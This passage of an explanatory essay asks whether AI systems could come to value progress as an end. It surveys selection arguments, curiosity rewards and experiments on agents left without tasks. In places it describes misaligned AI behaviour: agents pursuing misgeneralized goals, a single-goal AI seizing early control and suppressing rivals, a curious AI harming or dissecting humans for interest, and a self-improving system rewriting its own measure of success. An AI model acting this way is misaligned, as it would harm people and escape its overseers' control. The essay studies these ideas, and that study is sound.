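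Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too. She considers this weaker than her argument from the standard theory of rationality, since someone might reply that some beliefs also stay the same however much an agent thinks. The equations describe what an observer can infer from choices, and they don't show that the agent has no separate store of values.

Her example of a system that doesn't divide neatly is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A growing number of programs bet on the statements, a theorem-prover settles the bets it can, and the market prices serve as probabilities. Some statements can never be proved or disproved from the chosen axioms, and their prices can end up at almost any value. But those prices still change, because programs can profit when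 prices are inconsistent. If some of the statements described how valuable outcomes were, further thought would make an agent's values more consistent, but it wouldn't lead every agent to the same values.

Taylor sees something similar in people. She thinks some claims are more popular among people who have thought about them longer, such as the claim that a perfect digital copy of a person would be conscious. Thinking may have changed these people's minds, but people who already liked such ideas may also have spent more time thinking about them.

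Taylor's very rough guess is that values are about three degrees from diagonal, or nearly convergent, though she admits that it isn't clear what she is measuring. In a comment on her essay, Wei Dai argued that AI alignment matters as much as ever if mature superintelligences can end up with different values. He thought her view was closer in practice to Yudkowsky's than to Land's.

Taylor makes a good case that a growing mind's values are likely to change, but she doesn't show that they would change in favour of progress. A love of progress could itself be hard to translate into a new understanding of the world. After learning modern chemistry, an alchemist who had wanted to know ever more about turning lead into gold would have to decide whether he had wanted knowledge in general or only the secrets of alchemy.

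### Would minds that love growth win?

Even without the conceptual claim, Land could be right about selection. Suppose two lineages of AI start at the same size. One invests everything in growth and grows by 10% each period. The other spends a little of what it has on paperclips and grows by 9%. After $t$ periods, the faster lineage will be larger by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.09}\right)^t$$

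This ratio is about 2.5 after 100 periods and 96 after 500. If the two lineages split a fixed stock of resources in proportion to their sizes, the paperclip-makers would have about 29% of it after 100 periods and 1% after 500.

A small difference in growth can therefore matter a great deal if the competition lasts long enough. But if the paperclip-makers could grow at 9.9%, the other lineage would be only about 1.6 times as large after 500 periods. And if the paperclip-makers started with 99% of the resources, they would keep a majority for about 500 periods even if they grew at only 9%.

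A third lineage might want paperclips just as much but decide to make them later. It invests everything for now, so it also grows at 10% and never falls behind the lineage that loves growth. Selection eliminates agents that grow too slowly, so it favours growth, but it doesn't favour any particular motive for growing.

If the competition never ended, the savers might put off making paperclips forever, and an observer might never discover that they didn't care about growth for its own sake. If the competition did end, perhaps because the lineages made a reliable agreement to stop, the savers could start making paperclips without being outcompeted. Selection does favour patience, because agents that strongly preferred having paperclips now would spend too early and fall behind.

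Random changes in goals could still make the love of growth more common. Suppose one saver in a thousand switches from its original goal to loving growth each period. About 61% of the savers would still want paperclips after 500 periods, but fewer than 1% would after 5,000. This assumes that goals change in only one direction. If growth-lovers turned into savers at the same rate, the population would eventually be half savers and half growth-lovers. An agent that protects its goals would also try to prevent such changes.

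### Is an outside goal a handicap?

The savers keep up only if wanting paperclips puts them at no disadvantage while they wait. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace argues that such a goal is a disadvantage. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, and that an AI can do science and gather computing power without loving either. But lumpenspace doubts that a simple goal acquired in training would survive long competition and repeated self-improvement.

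An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changed. It would have to keep caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident of training. It would also have to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, while defending itself against rivals that had no such goal to protect. lumpenspace thinks these burdens could make it lose to those rivals.

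The savers could put off much of this work. While competing, they need only remember that they want paperclips, and they can decide exactly what counts as a paperclip when they start making them. A lover of intelligence has a translation problem too, because "intelligence" isn't a term in physics either. It would have to decide whether speed, memory or depth of understanding counted as more intelligence. It could avoid the problem by counting whatever helps it win as intelligence, but then its actual goal would be winning, and it would want progress only while progress helped it win.

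Another critic questioned whether an AI would mind that its goal was an accident of training. Humans know that evolution gave them many of their values for reasons they don't share, and they still care about their children. An AI could likewise understand exactly how it came to want paperclips and go on wanting them.

lumpenspace uses humans to argue that goals grow broader as intelligence grows. The essay suggests that an ancestral urge to explore the next valley became a project to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. An alien looking at the Large Hadron Collider, the essay adds, wouldn't take it for a device for hoarding calories. These are good examples of old drives leading to new pursuits. But the essay also mentions Las Vegas, where human intelligence has served much older desires. Greater intelligence seems to have given people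 more ways to satisfy many kinds of desire, including curiosity.

The selection claim also assumes that more intelligent agents win. lumpenspace argues that a claw helps an animal in one niche, while intelligence helps in all of them. One commenter offered ants as a counterexample, since they are very successful without being very intelligent. Simple AI agents could have even greater advantages. They could copy themselves very easily and take useful mechanisms from each other, so huge numbers of them might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, but simple AI agents might still win if they evolve much faster than ants do.

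Critics also objected that the essay misunderstands the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital presents as a claim about which AI designs are possible. One critic said it was trivially true that competition makes some goals more likely than others. The essay's defenders answered that people often use the thesis to dismiss predictions about what goals an AI will have. The essay can be right to object to that use even though it doesn't refute the thesis.

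lumpenspace regards early victory as the real crux. An AI with a simple goal might gain control before selection had time to act, then prevent any rival from appearing. The essay replies that it would still need a great deal of intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate threats. In the comments, the author compared it to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time but eventually declined. But those empires couldn't copy their rulers exactly or inspect their successors' minds. And even if keeping control did require endless research, a ruler that wanted paperclips would do the research to protect its paperclips.

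The essay lists findings that would count against its view, including AI models that perfectly preserve their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, and agents with rigid, narrow goals that routinely beat intelligence-seekers in complex environments. A sympathetic commenter still had trouble making the claim concrete enough to bet on. Another important test is whether the winners want intelligence for its own sake, which researchers could check by seeing whether they keep seeking it once it no longer helps them. Until someone shows this, it is plausible that agents shaped by long competition would seek intelligence, but unproven that they would have it as a terminal goal.

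### Goals that emerge along the way

Land, Taylor and lumpenspace begin with an agent that has goals and ask what will happen to those goals. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in *Open-Ended Intelligence* (2015), ask how such an agent comes to exist. They object to defining intelligence as skill at achieving given goals across a given set of problems, because this takes the agent, its goals and its problems for granted. For them, intelligence is the process that forms all three. Simple elements interact and begin to coordinate, and over time they form a more or less stable individual with its own way of making sense of its surroundings. Weinbaum and Veitas call this process individuation, a term they take from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon.

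Human development is a familiar example. A child may gradually acquire the ambition to become a violinist as she grows up, and later experience may replace it with another. She wasn't born with that goal, and she didn't develop in order to achieve it.

This account explains how an AI's goals could keep changing, but an AI whose goals keep changing doesn't necessarily have progress as a goal. Languages have changed for thousands of years, though few speakers wanted them to. An AI might want to prove theorems, then design gardens, then compose music, without ever wanting the series to continue. It might consider the change from theorems to gardens an improvement once it wanted to design gardens, but a disaster while it still wanted to prove theorems. To call the whole series progress, we would need a standard that applied to every stage, such as growing knowledge or better coordination, and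 the AI might not care about that standard at any stage.

The same process could produce an AI that loves progress for its own sake. But if its goals can change, further development could take that love away.

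## How could an AI come to value progress as an end?

An AI could come to value progress as an end if its designer rewarded learning directly, or if training turned a useful habit into a goal. It might also pick up the value from human writing, or arrive at it by thinking about what it wants. Researchers call all of these processes value formation.

Training may not produce the goal the trainer intended. A reward is a number that the training process uses to adjust the system. The finished system might pursue that number, what it was supposed to measure, or something that merely went along with it. Similarly, a dog that gets biscuits for fetching the newspaper may come to value the biscuits, the fetching or the run down the drive.

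### Rewards for learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, which usually depend on an outside task such as scoring points in a game. Intrinsic motivation is a reward computed from the agent's own learning or novelty instead. The simplest version pays for surprise. The agent predicts its next observation as $\hat o_{t+1}$, sees the real one, $o_{t+1}$, and receives the squared size of its mistake:

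$$r_t=\lVert o_{t+1}-\hat o_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

This works quite well in an orderly maze. Corridors the agent has already visited stop surprising it, so it moves on to new ones. But if the maze contains a television showing static, the agent can sit in front of it forever, because static is unpredictable and so the reward never runs out. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent then took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

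The usual repair is to reward improvement. Let $e_t(D)$ be the agent's error on some data $D$ after $t$ rounds of learning. Its *learning progress* is the amount by which the error has just fallen:

$$r_t=e_{t-1}(D)-e_t(D)$$

Static now pays nothing, since the error stays high.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990, proposed a more general version in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). Finding a pattern in data lets an agent store the data more briefly. Write $C(p,h)$ for the number of bits that a compression program $p$ needs to store $h$, the agent's whole history of observations. When the agent improves its program from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$, it earns the bits it saves:

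$$r_t=C(p_t,h)-C(p_{t+1},h)$$

Suppose an agent watches a thousand binary digits. If it has no idea what comes next, it predicts 0.5 every time, and its squared error is 0.25 per digit. Suppose also that it needs 30 bits to store the rule "alternate 0 and 1, a thousand times".

| What the agent watches | Reward for error, per digit | Learning progress, per digit | Compression progress, in total |
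|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.25, forever | 0 | 0 |
| 010101…, as it spots the pattern | 0.25, falling to 0 | 0.25, once | 970, once |
| 010101…, afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compression progress also gives the agent a reason to keep looking for new data. As long as the history stays the same, the savings add up to the difference in length between the first description and the last, so the agent can never get more than 1,000 bits of reward by finding shorter descriptions of these digits. To get more, it has to find new data with a pattern it doesn't yet know.

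That is fairly close to a love of discovery, but the formula rewards the number of bits saved, regardless of how important the discovery is. An agent given a new, easy cipher every morning could keep earning reward indefinitely, yet might never learn anything a scientist would call progress. An agent may also never come to love compression progress. If it computes the reward throughout its life and chooses actions to increase that reward, then compression progress is more or less what it wants. If the reward only shaped a network that engineers later froze, the network may have kept nothing except a habit of exploring unfamiliar places.

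Schmidhuber has long forecast that curious machines will pursue goals of their own. He expects most of them to leave for space, where there is far more energy and material than on Earth. Some will be fascinated by life, he says, at least until they fully understand it. This follows naturally from his formula, which gives no reward for studying a subject that is already fully understood. His forecast assumes that somebody will build powerful AI systems whose curiosity outweighs their assigned work, though customers mostly pay for the work.

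### When a useful habit becomes a goal

Training could produce something like curiosity without anyone designing a reward for it. Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the value of a situation $s$ from the reward $r$ that follows and the value of the next situation, $s'$:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}[\,r+\gamma V(s')\,]$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and opening a chest earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. Standing at the chest with the key is worth 1, and holding the key one step away is worth 0.9. The key gives no reward, but the system learns to treat having it as valuable.

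In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a game like this. Keys were scarce and chests were plentiful, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers then made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Knowledge could become an end in the same way as the keys. If an AI has trained on thousands of tasks where looking things up led to success, it may look things up even when nothing depends on the answer. But training might have strengthened only a fondness for running experiments, including ones whose results everyone knows, rather than a broader love of knowledge. Developers would also weaken the habit if they penalized wasted time and computing power.

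Human curiosity probably began in roughly this way, with evolution supplying the reward. It leads some people to spend their lives studying the moons of Saturn, but it also draws people to trivia such as celebrity gossip.

### Does an agent need boredom?

In *Varieties of Doom* (2025), John David Pressman, who writes about AI and trains language models, argues that boredom works more like a training objective, or a mechanism that intervenes when behaviour gets stuck, than like a taste for fat. Language models show why an agent might need this. They predict each word from the words before it, so repeating a word makes another repetition more likely, and the model can end up producing it over and over. Pressman interprets boredom as protection against such loops over longer periods, or as a push to explore more when learning slows down. He gives a 90% chance that advanced AIs would have a form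 of boredom people would recognise as valuable, and the same chance that they would keep actively learning. He advises readers to take his numbers "seriously but not literally".

Pressman also complains that the classic theory of utility can't express a preference such as missing summer in winter and winter in summer, but it can if it ranks whole years instead of single days. So an agent with an ordinary, fixed goal could want variety too.

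Preventing an AI from getting stuck in loops is not enough to make it value progress. A diner who refuses to eat the same dish two nights running can alternate between curry and soup forever. Similarly, penalising repeated words makes a language model choose different words, but these need not express a new idea. An incentive that depends on the rate of learning would work better, since the diner soon stops learning anything from alternating between the two dishes.

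The opposing view is that a mature agent wouldn't need boredom. Humans are born with a tendency to fear heights because it helped their ancestors survive, but an adult who understands falling can work out which ledges are dangerous. Similarly, an engineer might give a young AI a strong dislike of repetition and gradually remove it. By then the AI would have learned to notice when it was stuck and to judge what was worth exploring, as the earlier argument about value of information suggests.

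Both views could be right, since Pressman is predicting how working agents will be built and his opponents are describing what a finished agent could do without. But someone would still have to turn the boredom down, and if the engineers never do, or if the AI already values its own curiosity by the time it can edit itself, the drive may remain after it stops being useful.

### Agents that set their own goals

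Voyager, an agent that Wang, Xie, Jiang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft, chooses its own tasks. A language model proposes each task based on what the agent has and what it can do. Voyager then writes a program to do the task and keeps the programs that work, so that later ones can build on them. The developers instructed the language model to aim at discovering as many diverse things as possible, so although Voyager looks very much like a system with a love of progress, its pursuit of variety came from their instruction.

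*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu, Yue and colleagues, puts the taste into training instead. A language model invents programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, while a computer checks the answers. If the model solves a puzzle in a share $\bar s$ of its attempts, its reward for having proposed that puzzle is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}1-\bar s & \text{if } 0<\bar s<1\\ 0 & \text{if } \bar s=0 \text{ or } \bar s=1\end{cases}$$

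The model gets a reward of 0.875 for inventing a puzzle that it solves one time in eight, and no reward for one that it always or never solves. As the model improves, its old puzzles become too easy to earn a reward, so it has to invent harder ones.

Unlike plain novelty, this reward keeps up with growing skill, but it favors difficulty whether or not anyone learns from it. The noisy television problem could therefore recur in another form. Suppose a puzzle program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the model can only guess which of eight numbers comes out. If the model guesses right one time in eight, the reward for the puzzle is 0.875, even though the model learns nothing from it.

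An agent that generates its own goals still needs a standard for choosing them, and it will progress only to the extent that this standard selects goals that lead to progress.

### Values from human writing

A language model learns by predicting text, and a lot of that text praises discovery, but being able to predict a value isn't the same as holding it. Predicting a physicist's memoir takes some grasp of what it is to love physics. Predicting other texts takes the same grasp of the monk who considers the desire for novelty a trap, and of the weavers who smashed looms.

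Later training makes some of these voices more likely than others, and developers can aim for a curious one. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models, for example, lists curiosity among the traits the company hopes they will have. But training may produce only the manner of a curious person. Human raters can see follow-up questions and enthusiasm on the page, and may reward them whether or not the model would ever investigate anything unasked. What models do when given a free choice is better evidence of curiosity.

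Pressman thinks AI successors that start from human text could be close to people in temperament. He cites findings that large models tend to learn similar representations, even when trained on different tasks. But shared concepts don't guarantee shared goals, and Pressman grants that the space of possible goals stays vast even if all models have the same concepts. An OpenAI employee has also said that repeating part of the training with a different random seed gives a model a slightly different personality.

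It also matters which kind of love of progress a model absorbs. Some writers have valued knowledge that has no use, and the mathematician G. H. Hardy was proud that his own work had none. But most people who praise progress do so for benefits like vaccines, electric light and enough food. An AI that adopted this common view would want progress for somebody's benefit, and it might have little interest in human-independent development.

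### Could an AI give itself a new goal?

All the routes so far leave the AI with whatever goals training produced. The usual view in the literature on AI risk is that it would then keep its final goal, since any change would be a loss by that goal's standard. Dennis (2020) explains in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that this is why some people conclude that a friendly AI's goal must specify friendliness precisely.

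Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it steers itself, though it does not choose its own purpose. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, considers this an "oddly weak" idea of autonomy. Philosophers, following Kant, use the word for the capacity to give oneself the law. Totschnig's 2019 summary, also titled *Fully autonomous AI*, gives the example of an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to attaining knowledge or realising justice. He thinks an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal, but he claims only that nobody can rule this out, and he doesn't say that anyone could build such an AI today.

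Dennis reads Totschnig as saying that an intelligent system changes its goals through a complex understanding of them, and that its values control this process. If so, the values an AI already has would largely determine its new goals. Suppose an AI has the goal of writing accurate encyclopedia articles and starts to wonder why accuracy matters. If it cares about readers, it might take up teaching. If it cares about completeness, it might take up research and never stop. Reflection could turn a vague attraction to knowledge into a settled love of it, but an AI without that attraction would need some other reason to come to love knowledge.

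### Values that stop growing

A dispute in 2026 concerned whether an agent's values can run out. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang et al., 2026) describes an agent by its cognitive architecture $C$, its skills $U$ and its values $V$. Each dimension of $V$ stands for a human need, such as health, wealth or peace. In this framework, an agent that has met its basic needs comes to care about its reputation and responsibilities, and later about things like the rule of law. These new values give it reasons to learn new skills. *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark* (ICLR) describes a prototype from the same research programme, a simulated little girl called TongTong whose value system generates her desires and plans.

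He and colleagues ask whether this growth ever ends. They call this the "stopping problem", after the problem of telling whether a computer program will ever finish. An agent's values have converged if they approach a limit:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}V_t=V_\infty$$

He and colleagues give the example of a monkey that has learned to feed itself, survive and reproduce. It may see nothing else worth learning and stop trying to improve, which they call "lying flat". By its own values, the monkey is doing fine. Monkeys are physically able to make fire by rubbing sticks together, but they don't see why anyone would want to.

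Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, object that an agent can't create a new purpose by reweighting a fixed list of old ones. They start from the idea that a purpose determines which signals mean anything to an agent. Let $P_\phi(E)$ be the best performance at purpose $\phi$ that experience $E$ allows. If more experience never hurts and performance has an upper bound, there is a ceiling,

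$$P_\phi^*=\sup_E P_\phi(E),$$

and an agent that keeps gaining experience must eventually level off. To make real progress again, it has to adopt a purpose that gives meaning to signals it previously ignored.

The criticism that the value space is "fixed" fits He and colleagues' equations better than their prose. They say repeatedly that the space expands, through the agent's own experience and through imitation of others, as children copy their parents. But in their equations, $C$, $U$ and $V$ move around a space with given dimensions, and the equations don't explain how a new dimension would appear.

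The critics' argument also has a gap. A growing stream of experience need not bring an agent as close to the ceiling as we like in a finite number of steps, though they claim it always does. A student of French who reads more and more newspapers, but never hears anyone speak, will level off well short of fluency. An agent could likewise stall below its ceiling and never reach the point where it is supposed to look for a new purpose. A ceiling on performance also doesn't always end learning, as the bounded version of Zhu and Van Roy's row of switches showed.

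Hegelich and colleagues would give an agent a built-in directive to construct new purposes whenever its existing ones are exhausted or in conflict. This would discourage the agent from doing nothing, but the new purposes need not be better. An agent that had finished counting red cars could satisfy the directive by counting blue ones. The researchers set a stricter requirement for a new framework of thought, which must preserve the sound reasoning of the old one and settle at least one question that the old one couldn't. This is a standard of progress, but a weak one, because the question may not have been worth settling.

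It is also unclear whether the agent could revise the directive. If it could, it might drop the directive and lie flat. If it couldn't, its designers would have given it one fixed purpose, to keep finding new purposes.

He and colleagues trace innovation to unmet human needs, and their agent's values become more social as they expand. Such an agent could go on developing for a very long time, but it would do so for people rather than for the sake of progress.

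### Musk's maximally curious AI

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said he thought the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and would seek the truth. He argued that such an AI would find a universe with humanity much more interesting than one without, so it would want to keep people around. He preferred this to programming in a morality, partly because someone would have to choose whose morality to use. He also feared that a programmed morality could flip into its opposite, though he didn't make it clear why curiosity couldn't do the same.

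Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that month in "Contra The xAI Alignment Plan". He liked the spirit of the idea but thought it wouldn't work, and that it would be bad if it did. He thought it wouldn't work because developers don't know how to give an AI a goal of their choosing. They can reward behaviour that looks curious, but they can't choose what goal that reward produces.

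Alexander's second objection is that curious beings can harm the things that interest them. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as timing how long rats swim before they drown. He also doubted that leaving human society intact is an efficient way to study it, since an AI might learn more by dissecting some people and simulating the rest.

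The formulas for curiosity support him. An AI that wants surprise would prefer static to humanity. An AI that wants learning progress would find people interesting only while its predictions about them kept improving, and would drop them for anything that taught it more. If it learned 5 units a day from studying humans and 6 from studying a swarm of artificial creatures, it would have reason to give the swarm our electricity. Schmidhuber, who is enthusiastic about curious machines, concedes something similar when he says that life will fascinate them until they understand it.

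Musk's argument has some force. Human culture keeps producing new things, and an AI that destroyed it would lose whatever it could still have learned from it. But this gives the AI a reason to keep some humans alive, not a reason to want them to be well, because plagues and civil wars are interesting too.

Musk still held to the idea in late 2025, when he said in a podcast interview that truth, beauty and curiosity matter most for AI, and repeated that humanity's continuation would be more interesting than its end. xAI's safety rules have concentrated on truth. Its risk management framework of August 2025 tests how often a model lies under pressure and requires a rate below 50%, but it includes no test for curiosity.

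## What do today's AI systems do when they choose for themselves?

Researchers have begun to leave AI agents running without a task to see what they do. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as reading files, running programs or moving a character around a simulated world. These runs should give an agent with a strong love of progress a good chance to show it. So far, some agents have done almost nothing, some have invented games and experiments, and some have written philosophy about themselves.

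### Idle agents and busy ones

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten language models the files of imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing or a city dividing up a budget. The files contained real problems, including gaps in the records and overdue decisions. In 1,800 runs, the instructions were open, such as "Do what you want." The models read the records in 97% of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19%. A typical Llama run spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders and created four empty ones. When told to write a short summary, the models produced something in 86% of runs, though they read the records first in only half of them.

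In about a third of the open runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so some of this idleness may have been waiting. The models were also mostly small or fairly old by 2026 standards. But a lack of material doesn't explain the result, because the same models produced something about as often (16%) in nearly empty folders. Across the whole experiment, agents spent more than a quarter of all turns re-reading files that had not changed, which an agent that wanted to learn would have had little reason to do.

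*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a similar weakness. Researchers gave agents 100 steps to explore three test environments without a task, then counted how many of the important places, objects and situations each agent found. Open-source models explored rather little.

The agents in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) were much livelier. Thirteen copies of Claude Opus 4.7 each controlled a character on its own simulated island, which had hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. Each run lasted thirty hours. Every hour the island reset and the model lost its working memory, but it kept its notes. The agents climbed hills, built towers, went bowling with the rock and tested the island's physics. One accidentally threw the ring into the ocean and built a heart out of blocks as a memorial to it.

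Cloos and colleagues call this play because the agents made up their own rules, returned to old activities in new forms, pretended that objects were other things, and seemed to do it all for its own sake. They use the word to describe behaviour and take no position on whether the agents enjoyed themselves.

### Did they build on what they learned?

An agent can keep busy without making progress, so it matters whether the island agents got better at anything. After the agents' thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues compared the thirteen of them on some tasks with thirteen newcomers that ran on the same model but had no notes. In one hour, the experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the highest hill, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers.

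The notes made the difference. Six agents had discovered that a block flies much higher if the character throws it while jumping, which the island's designers hadn't known was possible. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, the agent needed nineteen minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest hill.

The agents also kept notes that were wrong. One agent had recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. Another decided that jumping was useless for climbing and never went onto a hill in thirty hours. Instead, it made pictures on the ground, a new one in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. The later pictures were different from the earlier ones but not better. Even the agent that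 lost the ring, which had run many experiments early on, spent most of its second fifteen hours laying out patterns.

These agents accumulated knowledge without being asked to, and then several of them turned to other things. This behavior fits a taste for variety at least as well as a desire for endless progress.

An earlier experiment produced a similar mixture of results. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to read at the start of the next. In all six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents took on projects. In one o3 run, each step built on the one before. The agent read up on ant colonies, then invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warning scents as well as attractive ones. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program to test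 the idea, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code, which it couldn't run.

All three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to the agent's own nature. One moved from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems, then to theories of consciousness, chaos and animal perception. It is harder to tell whether this run made progress. When the human operator questioned the link to Gödel, the agent conceded that it tended to make connections because they were beautiful rather than rigorous.

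No agent in any of the 18 runs asked for more capabilities. This is weak evidence against a strong desire for progress, because an agent that badly wanted to know whether its algorithm worked would have had good reason to ask for a way to run it. But ten cycles is a short time, and the agents may have treated their tools as fixed.

### How much comes from the instructions?

The island agents were told in a file that they were curious, got bored easily and loved learning new things. To test whether this explained their behaviour, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full instructions, including the personality file, to five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6, and these did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and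 as a group they spent more of their time organising files and resting.

Claude therefore didn't need the curious personality, and giving it to the other models wasn't enough. The difference probably comes from how the companies trained the models, though each model also ran inside different software. Even the shorter prompt wasn't entirely neutral, because those agents still had a file for recording acquired knowledge and techniques, which was a fairly strong hint to learn.

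Szeider's prompt arguably made exploration the agent's task. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", required it to choose what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!"

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six AI agents that ran for about twelve weeks with internet access. At first they did little except answer messages. Their software included text saying that they were assistants with no independent goals. In late April the researchers removed this text and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. The agents' self-started activity then rose steeply. One has composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another sold a collection of its essays to a stranger for $5.

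Masumori and colleagues made other changes during the same period, and they say they can't isolate the effect of the new wording. They also found that a model good at solving problems it is given is markedly worse at finding problems itself, even when its survival depends on them.

Researchers can't observe what these agents would do with no framing at all, because a language model always starts from some text, and every text suggests something. They can still check whether an interest persists across many different framings. An interest that appears only when the prompt suggests it is probably weak.

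### Choices between tasks

Anthropic publishes a long report, called a system card, with each major Claude model. The card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) included a welfare assessment, which looked at the model's task preferences among other things. If a model really has preferences, it may matter morally whether people satisfy them.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's preferences by offering it pairs from a set of 3,600 artificial tasks. According to *Task Preferences*, an online digest of the model's April 2026 system card, the best predictors of what Claude models choose are how helpful, harmless and difficult a task is. Mythos Preview's choices were more strongly linked to difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for agency, meaning complex tasks that leave room for independent exploration.

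This is probably the closest the published preference tests come to finding a taste for discovery. But a task can be difficult without leading to a discovery, like multiplying two fifty-digit numbers by hand. A statistically significant preference can also be weak. And the importance of helpfulness is evidence against a taste for discovery, since a model that chooses medical research over a pointless puzzle may choose it because it helps patients. A more direct test would offer only tasks that help nobody, such as proving a useless new theorem or copying out a useless old one.

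Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's choices fit together. If a model prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it should prefer tea to water. When all the choices are consistent in this way, it is possible to give every option $x$ a number $u(x)$, called its utility, so that

$$x \text{ is preferred to } y \iff u(x)>u(y).$$

Researchers found that models' choices became more consistent as the models became more capable, and concluded that large models have their own value systems, which developers didn't explicitly program.

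Consistency alone is limited evidence that a model values what it chooses, because a model that always picked the first option alphabetically would also be perfectly consistent. Nor does $u$ distinguish terminal goals from instrumental ones. A model might rank a new telescope above a new car park because it values astronomy for its own sake or as a way to benefit people, and $u$ would be the same. If a test forces a choice, even an indifferent model will seem to have a preference, so researchers need to reword the options, swap their order and allow "no preference" as an answer.

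Models' statements about themselves can also depend on what they have just read. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model estimated a 41% chance that its own interests matter morally. After it had access to a draft of its system card and other internal documents, its estimate fell to between 15% and 35%. The change may have been justified, but the answer it gave in one setting clearly wasn't a fixed opinion.

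### Conversations between two copies

When two copies of Claude 4 talk to each other without a topic, their conversations end in much the same way. The copies thank each other, speak of consciousness meeting itself, and finally exchange little more than emojis and descriptions of silence, which is far from scientific progress. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, an online post about the phenomenon, reports that about 100% of such conversations reach this state.

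This doesn't show that the models wanted to get there. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer described the behaviour as "some sort of feedback loop". If each copy answers warmth with slightly more warmth, the conversation will eventually become ecstatic. Similarly, two polite people can get stuck at a door because each insists that the other go first, even though neither wants to stay there.

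The two kinds of test also give conflicting results. When choosing between two tasks, Claude Opus 4 favoured practical work, such as writing a guide to building a cheap water filter, but it didn't turn to such work in free conversation. If the model wants anything, at least one of these tests must be a poor guide to what it wants.

### Who decides what counts as improvement?

Some AI systems improve themselves, which can look like a love of progress. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Zhang and colleagues built a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has it rewrite its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. Versions that work join the archive and can be picked for further rewriting. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, but it relies on tests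 instead of proofs.

Zhang and colleagues define self-improvement as a coding task. Their system can't change the rules for keeping the archive or choosing parents, and the agents get better at the skills measured by tests that people chose.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates each agent together with its descendants, a group called a clade. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 problems and its descendants average 52, while agent B solves only 45 but its descendants average 60. A scores higher now, but the system would favor modifying B because B's descendants do better. This rewards the capacity for further improvement, though the problems still define what counts as improvement.

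Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls the result fully open-ended and mentions performance gains in several domains. Those gains are still on tasks, and a process can be open-ended without having an open-ended goal. If a system could also rewrite its measure of success, it might pick one that it already satisfied.

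AI companies use their models for research on a much larger scale, but people still choose the direction. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous on any subset of Anthropic's research that the company had measured. OpenAI said the same month that people still set its research priorities. The models may do much of the work, but we can learn very little from this about what they would choose to study.

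### What would count as evidence of a terminal interest?

In most of these experiments, an agent couldn't really stop. If an island agent ended its turn, it automatically received a message asking it to continue. An agent that has to keep producing something has plenty of examples to follow in human writing, including many stories about castaways who explore their islands.

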